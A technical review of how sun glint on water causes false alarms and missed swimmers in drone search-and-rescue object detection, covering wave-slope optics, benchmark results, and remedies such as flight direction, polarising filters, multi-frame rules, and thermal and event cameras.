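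Suppose the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, or 50 degrees from the vertical, and the camera points straight down. The camera is directly above the water at the centre of the picture, so a facet there must tilt 25 degrees towards the sun, halfway between the sun and the camera, to reflect sunlight into the camera.

Near the edge of a typical wide-angle picture, a pixel on the side towards the sun is about 37 degrees off centre. From the patch of water it shows, the camera is 37 degrees from the vertical and the sun is 50 degrees from the vertical on the opposite side, so a facet needs a tilt of only (50 − 37)/2 = 6.5 degrees to reflect sunlight into the camera. At the edge away from the sun, the camera and the sun are on the same side of the vertical, so the facet needs a tilt of (50 + 37)/2 = 43.5 degrees, and waves that steep are very rare.

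How many facets have the required tilt depends on the wind. Cox and Munk photographed the glitter off Hawaii in 1951 from a B-17 bomber while a schooner below measured winds of 1 to 14 metres a second. They found that the mean square slope of the sea grows in a straight line with wind speed W:

mean square slope = 0.003 + 0.00512 × W

Slope here means the tangent of the tilt angle, and a 5 m/s wind gives a mean square slope of 0.0286. As a first approximation, the slopes follow a normal distribution, so the ratio of facets at tilt β to level facets is exp(−tan²β / 0.0286). This ratio is exp(−7.6), or 0.0005, at 25 degrees and exp(−0.45), or 0.64, at 6.5 degrees. The table gives the same calculation for other parts of the picture and for a stronger wind, with the density of level facets in the 5 m/s wind set to 1.

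| Part of the picture | Tilt needed | 5 m/s wind | 10 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge towards the sun (37° off centre) | 6.5° | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Halfway to that edge (18.5°) | 15.75° | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Centre | 25° | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Edge away from the sun (37°) | 43.5° | almost none | almost none |

Glint is therefore concentrated along the edge nearest the sun, where suitable facets are more than a thousand times as dense as at the centre. Doubling the wind speed reduces glint at that edge by about a third and makes it about 19 times as common at the centre. The calculation does not depend on the drone's height, so glint covers the same part of the picture at 30 metres as at 120.

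The sun's height matters even more than the wind. When the sun is 60 degrees high instead of 40, water facets at the centre of the picture need a tilt of only 15 degrees to reflect it into the camera, and in the same 5 m/s wind about 160 times as many facets there have the required tilt. This fits the guideline Edgington and colleagues follow, which is to fly when the sun is between 30 and 45 degrees high. The benefit of a lower sun can be lost if the camera turns towards it. For example, with the sun 40 degrees high and the camera facing it at a pitch of −40 degrees, level water at the centre of the picture reflects the sun directly into the camera.

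The figure for the centre is much less certain than the one for the sunward edge. Cox and Munk considered their fit adequate only up to 2.5 times the typical (root-mean-square) slope in each direction, which in a 5 m/s wind means tilts of about 16 to 17 degrees. Munk (2009) noted that this limit can lead to significant errors. Cox and Munk's data also had slightly more very steep facets than a normal distribution predicts, so the centre figure of 0.0005 is probably too low. The scatter of their measurements around the straight line could alone shift that figure to anywhere between about 0.00015 and 0.0013, but it hardly changes the value at the sunward edge.

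The formula is good enough for predicting where most of the glint will be. Mobley (2021), in *Cox-Munk Sea Surface Slope Statistics*, reports that it is still widely used, including by NASA to correct satellite images, although some later studies found that the slopes also depend on the temperature difference between air and sea.

In the same paper, Cox and Munk describe what looks like a single highlight as a cluster of several hundred tiny glitters, each perhaps a millimetre across. Combining this with the sun's apparent width of about half a degree gives roughly one highlight per one or two square metres of water at the sunward edge and a few per hectare at the centre. The estimate for the centre could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But a few isolated highlights on dark water may be easier to mistake for a swimmer than a dense field of them, because a swimmer's head also appears as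 an isolated spot.

### Why a detector takes a highlight for a person

A highlight and a head are about the same size in the picture. Cox and Munk's photographs could separate points 40 centimetres apart, so a highlight that appeared as one spot probably came from a patch of water no wider than that. Its intense light also spreads in the camera, making the spot many times larger than it would be with a perfect lens. The swimmer in Ning and Vandewalle's reduced frame covered about 8 by 9 pixels. At that size, a network can use little except brightness, colour and a rough outline, and a highlight can match a pale face or a small white hull on all three.

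Overexposure removes most of the remaining evidence that distinguishes glint from real objects. Water reflects only about 2% of the light that strikes it from nearly overhead, but the sun is so bright that this is still dazzling. Cox and Munk, using a red filter that favoured the glitter, found that near the brightest point of the pattern it was 15 to 500 times as bright as the other light from the sea. A camera pixel records all light above a certain brightness as the same maximum value, so glint, sunlit foam and a white hull can all become identical white patches with no texture.

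*Revolutionize the Oceanic Drone RGB Imagery with Pioneering Sun Glint Detection*, by Qin, Li and colleagues, notes that a person can spot glint in an image at first glance. Software struggled with the same images, which show coral reefs off Moorea in French Polynesia. A conventional classifier confused glint with bleached coral, and experts had to correct its labels by hand. Qin, Li and colleagues then trained a network only to find glint, and it reached an IoU of 81% on glint pixels, compared with more than 99% on the background. Human viewers probably use the whole area of glint and its position relative to the sun. In video they can also see it flicker, which a detector that examines one frame at a time cannot.

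Training makes the problem worse because a detector learns what empty water looks like only from its training images. In SearchWing, only 10% of the training images contain no boat, compared with half of the test images. The Finnish person-in-water set has no empty images. If the few empty frames show dull water, they give the network no examples of white spots that aren't objects.

Labelling can also remove the hardest examples. According to *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023*, the organisers blacked out regions with ambiguous objects before releasing the images in the second version of SeaDronesSee. A 2026 drone project described below marked glare-saturated regions in its footage as "ignore", so the network received no correction for anything it detected there. Annotators have good reason to exclude these regions, since they can't label what they can't see, but the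 detector then first encounters such regions on a real search.

*A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) trained two YOLO networks to find litter in rivers from fixed cameras and added images of bare, reflective water to the training set. These images helped until they made up about 20% of the set, but beyond that recall and AP50 fell steadily. This is some evidence that false detections are partly due to a lack of empty water in the training data, and that a detector also needs enough examples of real targets.

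### People hidden by glint

Glint also causes missed detections. It can surround a swimmer with spots of the same size and brightness, or overexpose that part of the image so that the swimmer disappears. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the image may be too dark.

In one of the 19 test clips in the 2023 MaCVi tracking contest, sun reflections made boats and swimmers hardly visible. The trackers averaged 34 out of 100 on that clip, the lowest for any clip, compared with 93 on the easiest. The clip also had a great deal of camera and drone movement, so the low score can't be attributed to reflections alone.

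Glint stays in the same part of the picture while the drone keeps its heading and camera angle, so whether it hides a person the whole time they are in view depends on their path across the picture. If the drone flies towards or away from the sun, a person on the water passes through the bright edge of the picture, and the detector gets some clear frames. If it flies across the sun's direction, a person who enters the picture along the bright edge stays in it until they leave. The detector then misses the person in frame after frame, and examining more frames does not help much.

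### What happened when reflections were painted out

It is hard to measure how much reflections harm detection because photographs with and without them usually differ in other ways, such as weather and location. Yalçın and Ekenel (2024), in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*, avoided this problem by testing eight detectors on the same photographs with and without the boats' reflections. They collected 152 photographs of boats on reflective water from Wikimedia Commons and marked 490 boats by hand. They then used software to make a copy of each photograph with the boats' reflections replaced by plausible plain water. The detectors had learned to recognise boats from everyday photographs and received no further training.

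Seven of the eight detectors scored higher without reflections. Their gains in mAP on the strict measure ranged from 1.2 points (45.0 to 46.2) to 9.6 points (28.8 to 38.4).

The eighth, Co-DETR, was the best of the group and scored 1.8 points lower on the painted pictures. Its false positives fell by 11.9%, so reflections had caused some of its false detections too. Its AP50 stayed at 81.1, and its score fell only under stricter rules for box placement. Yalçın and Ekenel suspect that the painting software caused the drop, because it sometimes extended a boat's hull downwards and made an accurate box look wrong. This is plausible, and the same flaw may have reduced the gains of the other seven.

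Much of the loss in accuracy came from badly placed boxes. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used older detector, removing reflections raised AP50 by 7.1 points and AP at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75 by 12.7 points. Many boxes had enclosed a boat together with its reflection, and these would still lead a rescuer to a real boat. The number of outright false positives fell by only 8%, from 7,571 to 6,958.

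Those large counts include every box, regardless of score. When Yalçın and Ekenel discarded Co-DETR's boxes scoring below 0.3, its false positives on the original pictures fell from 14,120 to 344, while its correct boxes fell from 483 to 428. They did not report how many of the remaining 344 lay on reflections, the figure that would matter to an operator. They designed a filter that removes some of these boxes, but it addresses mirror images, not glint.

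Most of the photographs show boats from the side, much as a camera on another vessel would. Mirror images are much less of a problem for a drone. On flat water, a boat's mirror image appears about as tall as its visible side, and both shrink to nothing as the camera turns to point straight down. The reflection is also faint from above, because water reflects about 2% of the light when viewed from overhead, 6% at 60 degrees from the vertical, and close to 100% only when the view skims the surface. A swimmer's head, which rises perhaps 25 centimetres above the water, leaves hardly any mirror image. The figures of 1.2 to 9.6 points are therefore a poor guide to a drone searching with a steep camera, though they may be relevant when it looks towards the horizon.

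One finding is more likely to apply to drone search and rescue. After Yalçın and Ekenel retrained Faster R-CNN on maritime images, removing reflections still raised its mAP by 4 points, so ordinary training on water scenes had not made the detector robust to reflections.

The method could also be applied to drone footage by painting out the glint and counting false detections and misses before and after. None of the studies discussed here did so.

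### Tests graded by amount of glare

Another approach is to sort real pictures by how much glare they contain and compare a detector's scores across the groups. Contests for boat-mounted cameras already do something similar. Yalçın and Ekenel report that in the 2024 MaCVi contest on outlining obstacles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80% in moderately reflective scenes and below 40% in highly reflective ones.

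*Glare-Aware Resi-YOLO* (Tsai and Hsieh, 2026) introduced a glare severity score for drones, defined as the share of pixels in a chosen region that are both bright (at least 217 out of 255) and nearly colourless (saturation of at most 38 out of 255). Tsai and Hsieh divided their test images into three glare bands and compared a standard small network, YOLO11n, with their modified version, Resi-YOLO.

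| Glare score | Share of test images | YOLO11n recall | Resi-YOLO recall | YOLO11n AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | 55% | 0.58 | 0.66 | 61.2 |
| 0.3–0.6 | 30% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 54.5 |
| 0.6–1.0 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 41.2 |

YOLO11n found about half as many targets in the worst glare as in the mildest, and the modified network lost about a third of its recall. On glare-heavy images, YOLO11n produced 3.2 false positives per image, compared with the 0.21 per sample calculated above for YOLOv8n on beach footage, although the two tests may have used different thresholds.

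These numbers may be unreliable. Several sentences in the preprint of February 2026 read like instructions from an unfilled template, such as "Provide exact probabilities and parameter ranges", and a caption calls one of the results tables an "ablation template". More seriously, YOLO11n's AP50 is 61.2 on both the whole test set and the low-glare band, and Resi-YOLO's is 65.1 on both. Since both networks scored lower in the other two bands, their overall scores should be lower than their low-glare scores. A simple weighted average of the bands gives about 56 for YOLO11n and 62 for Resi-YOLO. AP does not average exactly like this, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Perhaps the tables use different sets of images, or one set of figures was entered in the wrong place.

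The journal version, *Glare-Aware Resi-YOLO* (March 2026), improves on the earlier one by removing the template sentences from the sections on data and training and describing the team's own footage. That footage consists of about 2,500 frames from near Anping Port in Taiwan, taken at 30 to 120 metres, mostly between late morning and noon in November and December. The journal version keeps the high-glare results.

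Those results may be based on few images. The labels of SeaDronesSee's official test images are secret, so the images in the glare bands may come from the team's own footage. The preprint sets aside 10% of that footage for testing, or about 250 frames, which would leave fewer than 40 in the high-glare band.

The score is also a poor measure of the glint that leads to false detections of people. It counts foam, white hulls and the pale sheen of an overcast sky as glare, and it can leave out the yellow glitter of a low sun because that has too much colour. It also depends on the camera's exposure, so the journal version calls it a relative indicator. The more basic problem is that it measures area. A 3,840 by 2,160 pixel frame with a thousand sparkles of 100 pixels each, any of which a detector might mistake for a head, scores only about 0.01. This puts it in the lowest band, which the preprint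 describes as having "no direct reflections". The score may still predict misses well, because large white areas do hide targets.

Other recent work does not fill the gap. Satore and colleagues altered SeaDronesSee images to imitate noon, dawn, sunset, fog and cloud, which changes the type of light but does not test different levels of glare. *WA-YOLO* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for glare and low light, but it is designed for vessels on the surface. The direction of Tsai and Hsieh's result is believable because it agrees with the 2024 contest for boat-mounted cameras, but the size of the effect from a drone remains unknown.

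Existing data would allow a better test. Of the 14,227 images in the second version of SeaDronesSee, roughly 10,700 have a fuller flight record, typically including the time, position, heading and camera pitch. From these, software could calculate the sun's position and, for each pixel, the tilt a facet of the water surface would need to reflect sunlight into the camera. Researchers could then sort false detections and misses by that tilt. Errors from glint should become more common as the required tilt gets smaller, whereas errors from foam should depend little on it. Wind speed is not recorded and would have to come from weather archives.

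## Ways to reduce false detections from water, and what they cost

A remedy that removes false detections can also remove detections of real people, so judging it requires counting both. Most remedies for glint have only one of these counts or neither, and the one with the best measurements was tested on boats, not swimmers.

### Flight direction and camera angle

The easiest remedy is to keep glint out of the image. Edgington and colleagues fly their survey legs directly towards and away from the sun, which makes the light more even across the width of the image.

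The shape of the picture is another reason to fly towards or away from the sun rather than across its direction. A drone camera usually has the long side of its picture across the flight path. With a typical wide-angle lens pointing straight down, the picture reaches about 37 degrees to each side but only 23 degrees ahead and behind. When the sun is 40 degrees high, a wave at the sunward edge needs a tilt of only 6.5 degrees to reflect sunlight into the camera if the drone flies across the sun's direction, but 13.5 degrees if it flies towards or away from the sun. By Cox and Munk's formula for a 5 m/s wind, the density of suitably tilted wave surfaces at that edge falls from 0.64 to 0.13, where level surfaces count as 1, so the worst part of the picture has about a fifth as much glint.

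Tilting the camera away from the sun helps more. At a pitch of −70 degrees, facing away from the sun, waves at the sunward edge must tilt 23.5 degrees to reflect the sun into the camera, and the density falls to about 0.001. The formula is unreliable for waves this steep, but the reduction is large even if the figure is wrong by a factor of ten. However, the water at the far edge is about a quarter further from the camera than before, so people there look smaller. The camera also has to swing round at the end of each leg, because if it stays pitched 20 degrees forward, it faces the sun on every other leg and the density at the sunward edge rises to 0.88.

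None of this discards detections of real people, but it can lengthen the flight. Suppose a drone searches an area of 2 kilometres by 500 metres in strips 100 metres wide, flying at 10 metres a second. Five long legs or twenty short ones both total 10 kilometres, which takes about 17 minutes. If the drone has to fly short legs because of the sun's direction, and each turn takes ten seconds, the 15 extra turns add two and a half minutes.

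Unlike surveys, rescues cannot wait for the sun to reach the height Edgington and colleagues prefer, which happens only once or twice a day, depending on season and latitude. They did not count false detections with and without their flight rules, so any estimate of the benefit has to come from optics.

### Polarising filters

A polarising filter on the lens, turned the right way, dims reflections from water more than it dims the rest of the scene. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and direct sunlight vibrates equally in all such directions. Water reflects vibrations parallel to its surface more strongly than the others, so reflected light is partly polarised, meaning that one direction of vibration dominates. The filter absorbs light vibrating in that direction and passes light vibrating at right angles to it.

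A polarizing filter can remove reflections completely at Brewster's angle, where water reflects only light that vibrates parallel to its surface. The tangent of this angle equals the refractive index of water, about 1.34 for seawater, which gives 53 degrees from the perpendicular to the surface. For level water, that is a camera pitch of about −37 degrees. When the camera looks straight down at level water, the water reflects all vibrations equally, so the filter dims the reflected sky as much as it dims a swimmer.

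Sun glint is slightly different because it comes from tilted waves. The filter's effect depends on the angle at which sunlight strikes the wave, which is half the angle between the directions of the sun and the camera. The table uses the standard reflection equations for a camera pointing straight down, a sun 40 degrees high and a perfect polarising filter turned to block the glint. A perfect filter passes half of ordinary unpolarised light, so if it also passes 50% of the glint, it dims both equally.

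| Part of the picture | Angle at which sunlight strikes the wave | Share of glint that passes | Glint brightness relative to the scene, with no filter = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge away from the sun (37° off centre) | 6.5° | 49% | 0.98 |
| Centre | 25° | 35% | 0.70 |
| Edge towards the sun, short side (23°) | 36.5° | 18% | 0.35 |
| Edge towards the sun, long side (37°) | 43.5° | 7% | 0.14 |

Even a reduction to 0.14 may not be enough. Based on Cox and Munk's measurements, the brightest part of the glitter would still be 2 to 70 times as bright as the other light from the sea. Many highlights would still overexpose the camera. The filter would work best with the sun 37 degrees high and the camera facing it at a pitch of −37 degrees. But in that position level water reflects the sun straight into the lens, and turning the camera away would avoid most of the glint without a filter.

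The filter also has to match the flight direction. When the sun is directly ahead or behind, glint is polarized horizontally in the image, so the same setting works whether the drone flies toward or away from the sun. Edgington and colleagues therefore set their filter before take-off. If the drone turns to fly across the sun's direction, that setting passes most of the glint but blocks half of the other light, which makes the glint stand out up to nearly twice as much as with no filter.

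Venkatrayappa, Desolneux and colleagues (2020), in *Unidentified Floating Object detection in maritime environment using dictionary learning*, call a polarising lens an easy way to counter glint, and Edgington and colleagues write that their polarising filter can reduce glint significantly. Neither team reports how many false detections the filter removed. A polarising filter blocks at least half the light, so the camera needs about twice the exposure time. In bright sun, exposures are so short that this adds little blur.

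*Safe Path Planning and Observation Quality Enhancement Strategy for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2025) mentions another approach, which is to view the water from several angles. A reflection seen from one angle usually disappears from another, while a swimmer remains visible. Checking each alert from a second angle should therefore dismiss few real people, but if each check takes 20 seconds, 360 alerts per hour of searching would require two hours of checks.

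### Correcting the image or the list of boxes

Yalçın and Ekenel designed a filter that deletes boxes drawn around the mirror images of boats. They noticed that detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes on a real boat and fewer, less confident ones on its reflection. The filter adds up the confidence scores of all the boxes covering each pixel to make a heatmap for each object class. It then slides each box up by 1% of the height. If the average heat inside the box rises, there is probably a real boat just above, and the filter deletes the box as a reflection. It deletes only boxes scoring below 0.3.

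They tested the filter with Co-DETR on their 152 photographs of boats.

| | Boats found (of 490) | False boxes | False boxes per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 483 | 14,120 | 93 |
| Sliding filter | 475 | 9,228 | 61 |
| Plain threshold of 0.3 | 428 | 344 | 2 |

The filter removed 34.64% of the false detections and 1.65% of the true ones. It removed one real boat for about every 600 false detections, compared with one for every 250 with the plain threshold. The real boats it removed were mostly in marinas, where one boat appears just above another in the image.

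An operator could not work with 61 false boxes per photograph. The filter deletes only boxes below 0.3, so it does not help a team that already discards them. It might help a team that keeps boxes down to 0.1, as Taipalmaa and colleagues recommend, but Yalçın and Ekenel did not report results at that threshold.

The filter is also unsuitable for most drone searches, where glint is a bigger problem than mirror images. A sun glint has no real object above it, so the filter would usually keep its box. When two swimmers are close together, the filter might delete the lower-scoring box, as with boats in a marina.

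Glint can be removed from images before a detector runs on them. Qin and colleagues built software that finds and replaces glint in drone images of coral. A network marks the glinting pixels, then the software estimates how each point in the scene moves between overlapping frames and copies in the same point from a frame where it is free of glint. It fills any remaining gaps from the surrounding pixels. They tested the replacement step on clean images with artificial glint added. The restored images scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 means identical to the original, compared with 0.975 for filling the gaps only from nearby pixels. On real images, removing glint raised the mean IoU of a network that maps coral from 65% to 79%.

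Coral stays where it is and covers large areas, but a swimmer is small and can look like glint. If the network marks a pale head as glint in one frame, the software may restore it from the next, but if the network marks it in every frame, the software replaces the person with water before the detector runs. Taken together, Qin and colleagues' IoU figures for glint and background imply that the network mislabelled about one pixel in 200. In a 12-megapixel image that would be about 56,000 pixels, the area of about 90 swimmers' boxes at the size in the MOBDrone example. This probably overstates the danger, because they tested on patches chosen because they contained glint, and many of the errors may lie along the edges of highlights. A fair test would put swimmers in the glint and count how many the software erases.

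Edgington and colleagues use a simpler method, adapted from software that removes shiny spots from endoscope images. It removes some but not all reflections, and they don't report how many objects are lost in the process.

### Training with glare and empty sea

A detector can also learn to ignore glare if its training images contain some. Gonçalves and Damas (2022), in *Automatic detection of rescue targets in maritime search and rescue missions*, filmed naval cadets swimming across a channel of the river Tagus in the late afternoon, often with the camera facing the sun to capture glare. They retrained a small YOLO network on these images and others from a beach and YouTube videos. At a threshold of 0.4, the network reached 68% precision and 55% recall.

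Gonçalves and Damas did not train a version without the glare images, so their scores do not show how much those images helped. The test set had only 73 images, which came from the same two outings as most of the drone images used for training. In the examples they print, a network trained only on the YouTube images mistook people on a boat and on a dock for people in the water, and adding the river and beach images to the training set corrected this.

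The closest evidence on training with images of empty water is the river-litter experiment, in which too many of them lowered recall. If the same holds at sea, too many such images would make a detector miss more people. The best proportion for swimmers could be quite different, since a head looks much more like a highlight on the water than a floating bottle bank or a mat of litter does.

Cruz and Bernardino (2020), in *Learning Temporal Features for Detection on Maritime Airborne Video Sequences*, trained a network to label each pixel of a 300 by 300 map as boat or not boat, and penalised it whenever it labelled more than 5,000 of the 90,000 pixels as boat on average. This discourages the network from labelling a large area of glare as a vessel. A 120-metre ship seen from 100 metres would cover at most 4,000 pixels, so the penalty should cause few real boats to be missed. But it does nothing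 to prevent false detections from a single sparkle, which are the errors that matter when the target is a swimmer.

### Requiring a detection to last

Because glint flickers while a person stays in the water, Taipalmaa and colleagues counted a swimmer in their Finnish footage only if the detector reported one in at least half of a window's frames. Longer windows improved both precision and recall, with and without tiling. Tiling made the detector 16 times slower, but processing fewer frames can offset some of that slowdown, and the tiled detector still missed nobody when the team kept only one frame in ten of each five-second window.

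A rule like this helps a good detector and harms a weak one. The table shows the chance of an alert when a detector examines 20 frames of the same spot, assuming its results are independent between frames. The 2% for a patch of glinting water is invented.

| What is in view | At least 1 of 20 frames | At least 3 of 20 | At least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reported in 60% of frames | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 87% |
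| Person reported in 22% of frames | 99% | 85% | 0.5% |
| Patch of water reported in 2% of frames | 33% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

YOLOv8n had a recall of 22% per frame on blurred footage. At that recall, the half-the-frames rule would remove nearly all the false detections but also miss nearly all the people. Requiring detections in only three frames out of 20 would remove almost as many false detections and miss about one person in seven. Real results would be less extreme, because both misses and false detections cluster in time. Still, a service should choose the number of frames to suit its detector's recall at the altitude it flies, rather than copy the Finnish rule.

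The rule also works only if the person stays in view long enough. When a drone flies at 10 metres a second and an altitude of 30 metres, a typical camera pointing straight down keeps a person in view for about 2.5 seconds. That is half of a five-second window, so the detector would have to report the person in every frame that shows them. At 120 metres and the same speed, the person is in view for about ten seconds.

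A five-second window helps reject glint because of its length, not its number of frames. Venkatrayappa and colleagues looked for floating objects in video from ships and from the shore, and matched small image features from one frame to the next to keep objects and reject glint. This worked for minor glint, but at a high frame rate the same highlight lasted for many frames, matched, and caused false detections. A rule that requires a detection in three of five consecutive frames, like the one Xu and colleagues used, covers only about a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second, and a highlight might last that long. Sampling six frames a second for five seconds should take less computation and be less likely to let glint through.

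Their matching worked only with a still camera, and a drone's camera nearly always moves. Software on a drone would therefore have to correct for the drone's motion before deciding whether two boxes show the same thing. Otherwise it could mistake a bright patch of sea that produces a new sparkle in every frame for one lasting object. The motion can also help, because a person on the water moves across the picture as the drone flies past, while the glinting region stays in the same part of it.

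Rules based on persistence can't remove logs, buoys or rocks, because these persist as long as people do. They also don't help when the detector makes the same mistake repeatedly. On Littoinen, the lake that Taipalmaa and colleagues kept out of training, the tiled detector produced many false detections even with the window rule, and the detector without tiling missed more swimmers.

A network can also learn how to use several frames together, so the designer does not have to fix a rule. Cruz and Bernardino's 2020 system does this with a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. In one example from the paper, it follows a boat through severe glare in all four frames but finds a small life raft in only one. On footage of boats and rafts from a fixed-wing drone, it matched other detectors in easy conditions and did better in difficult ones. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration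 for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos*, Quan, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) instead stack consecutive frames into one input for an ordinary YOLO network. This adds little computation, and the network can learn that highlights flicker if the frames are far enough apart.

### Thermal and short-wave infrared cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, so sunlight on the waves affects it much less. In *Image Saliency Applied to Infrared Images for Unmanned Maritime Monitoring*, Cruz and Bernardino recorded 25 minutes of thermal video from a fixed-wing drone flying over two small boats and an empty life raft. Their software searched for areas that differed from the surrounding sea and produced few false detections. However, it missed the raft for long stretches, because the raft had no heat source and soon cooled to the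 temperature of the water.

People in the water pose a similar problem, because wet skin and clothing cool towards the temperature of the sea. *Low Contrast Challenge and Limitations of Thermal Drones* (2024) reports a night trial off Croatia in late summer, with waves of 1.25 to 2.5 metres and a sea temperature of 20.7°C. A volunteer in a swimsuit measured 22.5°C, 1.8 degrees warmer than the water, and was visible up to 110 metres, where the body covered three bright pixels. A volunteer in a survival suit was visible at 120 metres, the highest altitude flown, because the face stayed at 29°C and stood out against the suit, which was cooler than the sea.

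These limits are optimistic for an automatic detector because the researchers examined the images by eye and knew where the volunteers were. They judged that above about 60 metres operators need to look closely to recognise a person. They also did not count false detections, and a detector that accepts three-pixel spots could produce many of them from noise. The contrast would be better in a cold sea, at least until the person's face cools. Thermal cameras are therefore most useful at night, when an ordinary camera sees little, and as a check on the ordinary camera by day. Requiring both cameras to agree would remove most false detections from glint, but it would also miss anyone the thermal camera cannot distinguish from the water.

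Short-wave infrared cameras, which work at wavelengths between visible light and heat radiation, still record reflected sunlight, so glint remains. But they add colour information that helps distinguish glint from objects: the sea itself is almost black at these wavelengths, and a highlight has nearly the same spectrum as the sun, while paint, cloth and skin do not. In *Sun-glint false alarm mitigation in a maritime scenario*, Rossi, Riccobono and Landini (2014) put small man-made objects on the water near Pisa to simulate a rescue, then flew over them in an aeroplane with a camera that recorded many narrow colour bands, from visible light to short-wave infrared. Glint set off so many alarms that the objects were hard to find, so they filtered the alarms by comparing the spectrum and surroundings of each one. They report that this reduced the false alarms effectively, but their summary gives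 neither the number removed nor the number of objects lost.

### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera independently sends a signal, called an event, whenever the brightness it records changes by a set proportion. The camera has no frames or long exposures, so fast motion causes much less blur. It can also record very bright and very dark areas in the same scene, which could help with glint.

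Ning and Vandewalle tested the idea with simulated events instead of an event camera. Their software calculated from MOBDrone video which pixels would have fired as the brightness changed from frame to frame. Their detector, RVT-T, processes the last 200 milliseconds of events in four steps and retains information from the earlier ones. The two conventional detectors, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR-R18, each received a single ordinary image. All three were trained on 5,839 samples and tested on 843 from five recordings not used in training. The table gives AP for people on the strict measure, in per cent.

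| Images given to the conventional detectors | RVT-T (simulated events) | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-R18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.63 | 11.73 | 15.64 |
| A quarter of the brightness | 13.65 | 11.08 | 15.29 |
| 50 ms exposure | 15.63 | 8.93 | 14.30 |
| 100 ms exposure | 15.63 | 6.89 | 9.44 |
| 200 ms exposure | 15.63 | 3.85 | 4.81 |

The event system outperformed RT-DETR-R18 only on blurred images. It had no advantage on sharp images and did worse on dim images without added blur. With 100 milliseconds of blur, it found 57 more people than RT-DETR-R18 and produced 225 fewer false boxes. Compared with YOLOv8n, it found 126 more people but produced 151 more false boxes.

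The 15.63 stayed steady because Ning and Vandewalle blurred the images for the conventional detectors but always made the events from the original sharp video, reasoning that a real event camera would not blur. They also turned off most of the simulated sensor noise. Since the video has about 30 frames a second, the simulation contains no flicker faster than that, and it cannot recover detail in highlights that the original camera overexposed. The simulation is therefore a weak test of how an event camera would respond to glint.

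Waves and changing reflections alter the brightness and so trigger events in an event camera. In one of the published examples, events from the moving water surround a person. RVT-T misses the person, but RT-DETR-R18 finds them in the blurred image. An event camera thus reduces the misses that blur causes but may add false detections and other misses in rough or glittering water. Ning and Vandewalle suggest tracking candidate detections over time, combining events with ordinary images, and recording real events and video together in different sea states and light.

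The event system also needs more computing. On the small Jetson board, it took 136 milliseconds and used 2.02 joules per sample, compared with 59 milliseconds and 0.77 joules for RT-DETR-R18 and 21 milliseconds and 0.23 joules for YOLOv8n. At two samples a second, it would use about 4 watts, which is little compared with what a small drone's motors use.

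## Altitude, viewing angle and the size of a person in the image

Filters, extra training images and rules that combine several frames only help if the camera has recorded a person in enough detail. As a drone climbs, each image covers a wider area of sea, so a person takes up fewer pixels, and above some height the detector fails to detect people. That height depends on the lens, the camera, the network's input size and the viewing angle. A limit measured with one drone, such as 90 metres, must therefore be converted before it is applied to another.

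### How many pixels a person fills

Ground sampling distance is the width of sea surface that one image pixel covers. Makers often describe a drone's lens as "24 mm equivalent", meaning that it gives the same view as a 24 mm lens in front of a sensor 36 mm wide. The triangle between lens and sensor has the same shape as the triangle between lens and water, so the strip of water in the picture is 36/24 = 1.5 times as wide as the drone is high. From 100 metres, a camera pointing straight down covers a strip 150 metres wide. Dividing by the number of pixels across the picture gives the ground sampling distance:

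ground sampling distance = (altitude × sensor width) / (focal length × pixels across)

A still photograph 4,000 pixels wide has a ground sampling distance of 3.75 cm from that height, so a head 25 cm wide spans about 7 pixels. In full-HD video, which is 1,920 pixels wide, the same head spans 3 pixels. Taipalmaa and colleagues shrank their full-HD frames to a width of 480 pixels, so each pixel covers 31 cm and the head is smaller than one pixel.

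| Altitude | Width of strip | Head in a 4,000-pixel still | Head in full-HD video | Head in a 480-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 45 m | 22 pixels | 11 pixels | 2.7 pixels |
| 60 m | 90 m | 11 pixels | 5.3 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 100 m | 150 m | 6.7 pixels | 3.2 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 120 m | 180 m | 5.6 pixels | 2.7 pixels | 0.7 pixels |

The number of pixels on a person falls with the square of the altitude, so a person seen from 120 metres covers a sixteenth of the pixels they would cover from 30. A swimmer stretched out at the surface, about 1.6 metres long, still spans 5 pixels in the 480-pixel input from 100 metres. Someone floating upright shows little more than a head, so the detector stops detecting them at a lower altitude.

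### Why small targets disappear inside the network

Shrinking the image can remove a person before the network processes it. A round head 25 cm across fills at most half of a pixel that covers 31 cm of sea. If the software averages neighbouring pixels as it shrinks the image, the head's contrast with the water falls by at least half, and by more if the head straddles several pixels. Other software skips pixels instead. Ning and Vandewalle kept only every third pixel in each direction. With that method, a spot two pixels wide disappears in five of its nine possible positions relative to the kept pixels, and keeps its full contrast in the other four.

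The network then shrinks the image further. YOLOv11, a recent YOLO network, halves the width and height of its input five times, producing a coarser grid of cells each time (Ruan, He and Tong, 2026, *SeaLSOD-YOLO*). After three halvings a cell corresponds to 8 by 8 input pixels, and after five to 32 by 32. The width of a cell in input pixels is called the stride. YOLO networks usually predict boxes from the grids with strides of 8, 16 and 32.

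In Ning and Vandewalle's example, the person measures 8 by 9 pixels after the image is shrunk, which fills about one cell of the finest of these grids and a fourteenth of a cell in the coarsest. An object smaller than a cell can still leave a trace, because each cell holds many numbers and draws on the pixels around it. But each halving of the resolution mixes the person's few pixels with more of the surrounding water, and on a rough sea the remaining trace may look much like that of a ripple.

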